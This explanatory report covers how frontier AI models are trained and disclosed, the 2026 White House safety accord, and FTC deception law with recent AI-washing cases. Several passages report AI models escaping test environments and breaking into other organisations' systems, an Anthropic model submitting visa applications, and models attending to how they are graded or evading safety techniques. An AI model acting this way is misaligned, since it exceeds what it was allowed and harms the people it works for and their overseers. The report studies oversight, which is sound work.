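# Oversight of how AI companies market and train their models

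## What AI companies claim, how models are trained and who oversees them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Laws and policy papers call these companies frontier developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Oversight of these companies concerns what they may say about their products and what they must disclose about how they made them.

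Oversight is difficult mostly because developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers do nearly all of this work in private, so customers, investors and regulators see only the finished product and whatever the developer chose to write about it.

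### How a model is made

Developers begin by collecting text, images, audio and video. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, material from partners, and whatever users, paid trainers and researchers supply or generate. OpenAI also increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models help to write. Filters then remove spam, hate speech, adult content and duplicates. Anthropic describes much the same procedure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and calls the result a "proprietary mix". Website owners can see that Anthropic's crawler, the program that fetches pages, has visited their sites, but only Anthropic knows which pages survived the filters, which private datasets it used and in what proportions it combined everything.

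In pre-training, the model learns from this material by predicting what comes next. OpenAI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do.

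Developers know how much computing power they used to train a model, but they seldom reveal it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), a yearly rating of developers' openness, found that companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Still, secrecy about computing power is a problem for a law like SB 53, whose coverage depends on how much a developer uses.

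After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then shapes its behavior, partly through human judgment. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* mentions feedback from trainers, employees, users and "red teamers", people who attack a model to find its faults. Much of the rest of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which software or another model scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The *International AI Safety Report* says recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

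Outsiders do not see the instructions given to raters, the scoring rules, or what the model did during training. Anthropic, for instance, found that Mythos 5 showed more signs of considering how it would be graded as training progressed, a finding that required access to partly trained versions of the model.

Developers then test the model for usefulness and for danger. Outside groups often test it too (the research organization METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5), but the developer decides who gets access, which version of the model they see and which of its own tests to run. The developer also knows things about its scores that readers can't. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, on September 22, because it had misconfigured the original tests. Nothing in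 the first version would have alerted a reader. But the *International AI Safety Report* warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and a developer whose model does this may miss a dangerous ability along with everyone else.

Developers decide when to release a model, who can use it and in what form. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had filters that blocked risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, had the relevant filters lifted. OpenAI's staff used Astra internally before the public could. After release, only the developer sees how people use the model across all its customers, and it can change the product at short notice. Two days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic revised its published account of the model because it had changed how the model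 handles requests for help with building frontier models.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Most of what the public knows about these stages comes from documents that the developers write themselves. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards in much more detail than its training. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs past 300 pages, with about 120 on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), more than 50 on scores in tests of ability, and less than a page on training data and process. OpenAI's card for Astra has a single sentence on the training data, which describes the datasets as diverse and filtered by the company.

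Developers have also skipped such documents or published them late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. In it, the company names the severe risks it will test for, sets capability thresholds, and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

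OpenAI's Astra is an example of how a framework operates. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. Its framework called for safeguards even on internal use, and OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and set up monitoring that pages staff who can stop the model's work.

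Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In both cases the company had written the threshold, chosen the tests and made the final decision.

### Four kinds of claim

Companies also describe their models in launch posts, help pages, advertisements and financial filings. Sorting these statements by subject helps because different people rely on each kind and different evidence would disprove it.

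Capability claims are about what a model can do. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was a hundredth of its size. The company said it intended to publish the results in the coming months. Customers can test many such claims themselves, but they had to take this one on trust until publication.

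Safety claims are usually harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To repeat the simulation, an outsider would need the tasks, the system that raised the flags and the rule for what counts as severe. Customers also cannot tell from a ratio alone how often the model misbehaves.

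The meaning of data and privacy claims depends heavily on their wording. In its account of how it develops its models, OpenAI says "we do not intentionally gather data from sources known to be behind paywalls". This statement could be true even if the training data included a subscriber-only article that somebody had copied to a free website. To refute it, a critic would need evidence of what OpenAI knew and intended, as well as what it collected.

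AI companies also describe their models to investors. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in October 2026, is part of its S-1, the form that US companies must file before first selling stock to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

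Marketing rewards optimism, but a company that plays down a risk in a filing invites shareholder lawsuits if the risk comes true, so filings tend to be gloomier than launch posts. Anthropic's June system card had rated the risk from misalignment "very low". That does not contradict the filing, since the card assesses a particular model and the filing looks ahead. But a customer who read only the card and an investor who read only the filing could form rather different views of the company.

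### Three tools applied to one sentence

Regulators have three main tools short of deciding which models may be sold: disclosure rules, audits and rules on marketing claims. To see how these differ, suppose a developer claims on its website, "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release."

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish specified information or give it to a regulator. It might require a developer to list the abilities it tests for, its methods and its results, even if the developer had never advertised its testing. Readers might then learn that the tests covered biological weapons but not hacking, or that "every model" left out minor updates. The information would still be the developer's own account, which could be inaccurate despite the duty to publish it.

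In an audit, someone from outside the company applies stated criteria and has access to non-public evidence. To check this claim, the auditor would want the dated test logs and a record of which version of the model took each test. These might show that the developer ran the tests on an earlier version or finished them a week after launch. If the criteria require a test but don't specify how hard it has to be, a weak test will satisfy them.

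A marketing-claim rule governs what a company may say about its product and what proof, or substantiation, it must hold before saying it. In US consumer law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and an omission can be deceptive too. Suppose a developer truthfully says on its website that it tests every model for dangers, but releases one that it found to be dangerous. A regulator could bring a case because many customers would have taken the statement to mean that dangerous models are not released. The regulator would have no such case against a developer that had said nothing about testing, so a cautious legal department may respond to the rule by deleting the statement.

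The tools also work together. Once a developer has to publish its test results, an auditor can verify them and a consumer agency can compare them with the advertising.

### The overseers

No single agency is in charge of all this. The main ones are:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices and, as Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.
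- State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection laws and can sue without waiting for a federal agency.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors; Anthropic (2026), announcing its draft filing in June, noted that it could go public only after the SEC had completed its review.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53.
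- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

People disagree about how much to add to these arrangements. Some would let developers police themselves. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders agreed to do so in an accord signed at the White House one day before news of the FTC's investigation broke. Others hold that existing law already covers false claims about AI and that agencies need only enforce it. Some want to require developers to publish their risk assessments, and some versions of this proposal also cover facts about training. Those who doubt that a company will report candidly on itself favor mandatory audits. The most demanding proposal would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved it.

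## The case for letting companies police themselves

Most people who want to regulate AI companies start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. Those who would rather let the companies police themselves, including President Donald Trump, can use the same fact to argue that developers are the best people to write the tests and choose the safeguards. For example, Anthropic's own staff caught Mythos 5's growing attention to how it would be graded, which an official working from a checklist would probably have missed.

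Legislatures are also slow. The threshold in California's SB 53 counts only the computing power used to train a model, though developers now also improve results by using more of it when the model runs. A law that prescribed particular tests would become outdated even faster. Once models learn to recognize a test, its results are much less informative, but developers would have to keep running it until the legislature amended the law. A company can rewrite its own standard in a week. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) cites Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who makes the related point that the innovation companies need room for includes work on making models safer.

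Another argument is competition with China. Trump describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". If a licensing office delayed every American model for six months while Chinese developers released theirs on schedule, customers would switch, the revenue that pays for research (including safety research) would go abroad, and the US would have less say over how anyone builds the most capable systems. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

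Finally, a developer has a lot to lose from a disaster. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies sometimes hold back. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

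OpenAI is also a counterexample. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a September 29 *New York Times* report about safety warnings that OpenAI's leaders received from inside the company and dismissed. Months later, the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. Somebody inside the company evidently had the relevant knowledge, but that didn't determine what the company did.

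### Earlier promises

Voluntary commitments predate the current administration. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House secured a set from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main promises: to test products internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content with watermarks or other technology, and share information about risks and vulnerabilities.

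The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Researchers have since found the companies' record of keeping these promises uneven.

The Biden administration meant the commitments as a first step. When it announced them, it said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The order came in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed a law to replace it. Supporters of voluntary pledges often say that legislators can strengthen them later, but the White House had a fairly definite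 plan to do so in 2023, and it failed.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday.

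Developers who take part let the government look for dangerous hacking abilities while there is still time to fix problems. But the public can't find out what the government looks for. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went over the testing framework in August with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and that the White House said it had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

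There is a decent argument for keeping test questions secret. A developer who has seen them can train a model to pass, and a detailed list of hacking tests might help hackers. But this argument doesn't obviously justify withholding the subjects tested or the pass mark, and without those a customer can't tell what a model has passed.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the fullest expression so far of the self-policing view. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump prefers the term, and the day he signed the accord, he ordered federal agencies to use it. He signed with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), which is now part of SpaceX, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

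Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan's (2026) *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both had signed the 2023 commitments. Because the accord is voluntary, it does not cover these two major companies.

The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

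1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
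4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all of this, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The line about hacking follows recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. If this happened again at a company that followed the accord, its monitoring should detect the model's actions as they happen. The internal team should then find out why the test environment was open to the internet, and the auditor should check that the fix works. If nobody fixed the problem, the board committee should hear about it. This is a sensible arrangement, since each layer covers for a lapse in the one before, but all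 the reports stay inside the company except for whatever the auditor keeps.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. It does allow for the possibility of future ones: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This is a weaker commitment than in 2023, when the White House was already drafting an order and promising to seek legislation. Still, six companies have agreed that their own safety practices might one day become law, and they may find it harder to call those practices unworkable later.

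### What the deadlines require

The September text had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

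These dates are a real addition. Going from a pledge to a timetable took about nine weeks, and Congress seldom moves that fast. But the first deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline to finish any work. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, even if it didn't receive the report until 2028.

The dates are also in an odd order. The minimum internal standards would be the most natural criteria for these audits, but they are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. Perhaps the auditors will help shape those standards, which could improve them but would also leave the auditors grading something they had partly designed. And since the standards are internal, each company may well have a different minimum, in which case two companies with clean audits would have met different standards.

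### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on October 4 to deal with these issues, called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; Scott Kupor; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to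 ignore its safeguards). The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on how to protect computer networks and essential infrastructure, on biological risks and other uses of AI that could do either good or harm, and on "model control and accountability".

The task force's first case came before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders responded that they would not put up with late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported. But the October 15 meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the accord provides no penalty for a company that reports late. The leaders do hold other offices with considerable powers, especially Ferguson, and a company might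 reasonably hesitate to annoy them. This kind of pressure can work, but it depends on who holds the offices and how they feel about a particular company, which makes it a strange basis for a safety standard.

### How self-regulation works in finance

A more durable version of the idea would be a self-regulatory organization, a private body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms. Its members fund it, and it relies heavily on people who know the business. It writes conduct rules, examines firms' books, and can fine, suspend or expel firms and brokers that break its rules.

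FINRA's power over its members comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. FINRA must submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves or rejects most changes. A firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court. The commission also inspects FINRA and can discipline it for failing to enforce its own rules.

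Having practitioners write the detailed rules under a public agency's oversight addresses much of the argument that companies should police themselves because they have the expertise and can act quickly. Practitioners can revise the rules without an act of Congress, while the agency guards against rules that merely suit the industry.

Very little of this exists for AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but no law makes developers join it and it cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. The accord's regular meetings could produce good standards, but a company that ignored them or left the group would lose only some goodwill. Government officials run the Super Intelligence Force, but no statute specifies which industry rules it should approve or what it should do when a company breaks one. So anyone who cites finance as a model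 for AI is arguing for legislation, though of a fairly flexible kind.

### Objections and replies

One of the critics' two main complaints when the companies signed was that the accord's language was vague. It promises "robust internal controls", which a company could claim to have whether it had fifty engineers watching its models around the clock or two people reading a weekly summary. Supporters can fairly reply that a two-page agreement was never going to contain technical standards, and that the companies have since agreed to produce some. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what standards the companies write by January 31 and whether they let others read them.

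The second complaint concerned enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions that developers make because they are racing each other. Pascal thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risk.

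Trump's answer was that the companies have their own survival at stake and are "really going to be policing each other". Their survival is at stake, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a serious accident could do much more harm than that. A careful developer also loses time immediately, while the accident it is trying to prevent may never happen. Rivals have the skill and the motive to expose one another, and they can test each other's released products, but they can't see the training runs, internal tests or unreleased models where several of this year's incidents began.

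The China argument is the hardest for critics to dismiss, but it applies much more to some rules than to others. A requirement to wait for government approval could delay a developer by months. A law that only made the accord's four steps compulsory should hardly slow down signatories that intend to keep their promises. It would add some legal costs, and a badly drafted law could freeze today's practices. It would also cover Microsoft and Amazon. Trump himself says that the US is "leading by a lot", and a large lead would leave time for an audit.

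The signatories do not all share Trump's view. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had called for "mandatory safety testing" two months earlier. His signature is evidence that Anthropic thought the four steps were worth taking, but it doesn't show that he thinks they are enough.

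Existing law may penalize a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never gets one. The company may have deceived its customers, and Ferguson's own agency enforces the law against that.

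## The case for relying on existing law against deception

Ferguson thinks the laws his agency already enforces are enough for now. Laura Kim, a lawyer at Covington who used to work at the FTC, quotes his view that it "would be foolish" to impose comprehensive regulations at the start of a possible technological revolution. He would enforce existing law against illegal conduct "when it involves AI no differently than when it does not".

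The simplest argument for this position is that lying about an AI product is already illegal, just as lying about a mattress is, so Congress doesn't need a special law for chatbots. Enforcement after the fact also puts most of the cost on the company that made the suspicious claim. A disclosure law costs every developer money, including the honest ones, and the legal bills are harder on a small developer than on Google.

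The law against deception also doesn't depend on predictions about technology like the one SB 53's drafters made when they set its computing threshold. The agency compares what a company said with what its product did, and it can do this even for products nobody had imagined when Congress wrote the law.

Supporters also think that enforcement helps the industry. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argued in 2025 that people won't adopt AI widely unless they can trust the market for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). Supporters can still be critical of AI companies. Ferguson said in December 2025 that the companies' claims are "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate".

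### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't define deception. In October 1983 the commission sent Congress its *Policy Statement on Deception*, which explained its three-step test for deception. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still uses the test.

The FTC first looks for a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead people. It doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. The meaning of an express claim, such as "98 percent accurate", is clear from its words. An implied claim is one that people take from the advertisement as a whole, though no sentence states it. If a developer's video shows a doctor reading a diagnosis off a screen and starting treatment, viewers may well conclude that doctors can rely on the model. The FTC can often identify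 an implied claim from the advertisement alone, but sometimes it needs a survey or other outside evidence of what people understood.

The agency then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. A company isn't liable for every unreasonable misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print often fails to correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a pitch to hospital software buyers by what such buyers know.

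The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration, or puffery, but it rejected that defense from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". A developer can probably call its assistant "delightful", but calling it "expert-level" is riskier.

Finally, the claim has to be material, meaning it is likely to affect whether people buy a product or how they use it. This is usually easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies seldom pay to advertise things that customers don't care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

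### Proof before the claim

Even a true claim can break the law if the company had no good evidence for it at the time. This rule comes from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had advertised that one of its products would anesthetize nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC declared that the company needed support for this claim before making it. A law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, quotes the commission's warning that an unsupported claim is illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the FTC reasoned that a buyer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" on whether a product works.

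How much evidence is enough? The commission asked for public comments on the doctrine in March 1983 and then set out its answer in the FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation*. If an advertisement mentions a level of proof ("tests prove"), the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC considers:

- the type of claim and the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true
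- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

A developer would need very little evidence to claim that its model suggests better recipes, but a serious clinical study to claim that it reads X-rays as well as a radiologist. The company can't escape liability by running the study after making the claim, though the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true.

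This doctrine suits AI rather well because the regulator doesn't have to find out for itself whether a company's claim is true. It can request the company's evidence through a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents or testimony. If the company had no evidence when it made the claim, it has broken the law.

The FTC's history also gives some support to going case by case. From the summer of 1971, it required major advertisers to submit proof of their claims, often through "rounds" of demands to a whole industry. It later concluded that the rounds had been costly and brought "little or no law enforcement benefit" over individual requests. This raises a serious concern about requiring every AI developer to file regular paperwork. However, the FTC considered only the benefit to its own cases, not what customers or researchers might have learned from the filings.

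### The cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people or treat them unfairly. Many of its AI cases since then concern AI washing, or false or exaggerated claims about what a product's AI does or whether it uses AI at all. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted thirteen such cases from 2024 to May 2026, and Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) still counted thirteen in late August. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) puts the number at more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of four by late August of that year.

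The cases continued under a new administration, which supports relying on them. But the twelfth came in August 2025, so by these tallies the FTC brought only one more in the following year.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98 percent accurate. In testing, it was around 53 percent accurate on non-academic text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Mufarrige said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's further allegation that Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on such text, so the accuracy claim was unsupported as well as false.

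The remedy was mild. Workado paid nothing, but it must now have and keep evidence for its accuracy claims, email customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The terms the FTC published in May 2025 also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, so the FTC in effect used a deception case to write a small disclosure rule for one company.

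Air AI sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that it said would replace their sales staff. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) describes the company's promises that the tool had "infinite memory, perfect recall" and could act on its own across more than 5,000 applications. The FTC alleged that the tool often couldn't place a call or take down an email address, and that customers had to script an answer to every question in advance. Air AI also promised large earnings, and refunds that it rarely paid. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. In March 2026 the company agreed to a ban on selling business opportunities and a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of the judgment because the defendants couldn't pay.

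Growth Cave told customers that its "AI software" would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and enter their own messages to customers. It also alleged that the operation cost consumers nearly $50 million. In the January 2026 settlement, one of the two chief executives agreed to sell a multimillion-dollar house and the other a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. The settlement also bars both from falsely claiming that AI will make a product more profitable or efficient. AI was a fairly small part of the case, which mostly concerned an old kind of get-rich scheme.

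Cox Media Group (CMG) advertised an AI-powered service called "Active Listening", which would supposedly pick up conversations near people's smart devices and target them with local ads. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and CMG and two smaller firms were reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup. The firms also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting an app's terms of service when they downloaded it. The FTC noted that if the product had worked, collecting voice data on that basis would also have been illegal. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 for customer refunds, and the FTC made the orders final on August 27, 2026.

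A few cases involve claims closer to safety. The FTC took action against IntelliVision for claiming that its facial recognition software was free of gender or racial bias, and against Evolv over its AI-powered security scanners. Evolv's settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days, according to the trade publication Everything-PR. The doctrine can handle claims about whether a product keeps people safe, at least when a tester can check them directly, such as by carrying a knife through a scanner.

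Deterrence depends partly on how much money a company stands to lose. When a company has violated only Section 5, the FTC generally can't fine it for a first offense. To win refunds without a settlement, the agency must first obtain a final administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court. Only a company that violates an existing order faces civil penalties, of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC had more options against Air AI because it could also rely on its telemarketing and business opportunity rules. But a frontier developer that made one false claim about its model might face little from the FTC beyond an order to stop, some legal fees and brief bad publicity.

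### Why the FTC set aside its Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of unfairness and of providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, meaning tools that other people could use to deceive. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned it from offering a review generator. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. On December 22, 2025, as chairman, he and the only other remaining commissioner set the order aside.

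The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the two commissioners' reasons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review old orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". More importantly, the commissioners thought Rytr hadn't broken the law. The original complaint did not allege that Rytr had produced deceptive marketing itself, that it knew or should have known customers were using the reviews illegally, or even that anyone had published a fake review. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the FTC's theory would equally condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

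The comparison to a pencil is a little generous to Rytr, which offered a feature for writing reviews. But the commissioners had a point, because the case didn't depend on any false statement by Rytr. The FTC still uses the "means and instrumentalities" theory when a supplier writes the misleading sales material, as it did against CMG's two partners. It has given up a broader version that might have applied to a developer whose customers misuse an honestly advertised model.

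The reversal also shows how much this approach depends on who runs the agency. The Supreme Court has since allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026), so enforcement will probably follow the White House's wishes more closely. The FTC can also broaden what it considers "deceptive". In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which developers may be deceiving consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws.

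### States, rivals and investors

Some enforcers other than the FTC have obtained more interesting results. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false output that a model presents as fact. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that whenever it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculates them or have an independent auditor check them.

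This may be the most useful precedent for frontier developers, since OpenAI's figures on Astra's misbehavior also depend on what the company counts as severe. Texas didn't need an AI statute to make Pieces explain its error rates, but Pieces could also comply by no longer publishing them.

Competitors can sue each other under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The plaintiff must show that:

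1. the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising;
2. the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience;
3. the deception was material;
4. the defendant put the statement into interstate commerce; and
5. the statement has injured the plaintiff or probably will.

If the statement is literally false, such as "AI-powered" for a product with no AI in it, the court can presume deception without a survey. It can also halt the advertising before trial and award the plaintiff the defendant's profits. In principle, this makes good use of rivals' ability to test each other's released products. Troutman describes competitors as increasingly willing to sue over AI washing, but its leading example is a class action by consumers. Perhaps developers avoid suing because they make similar claims and don't want a judge to examine their own.

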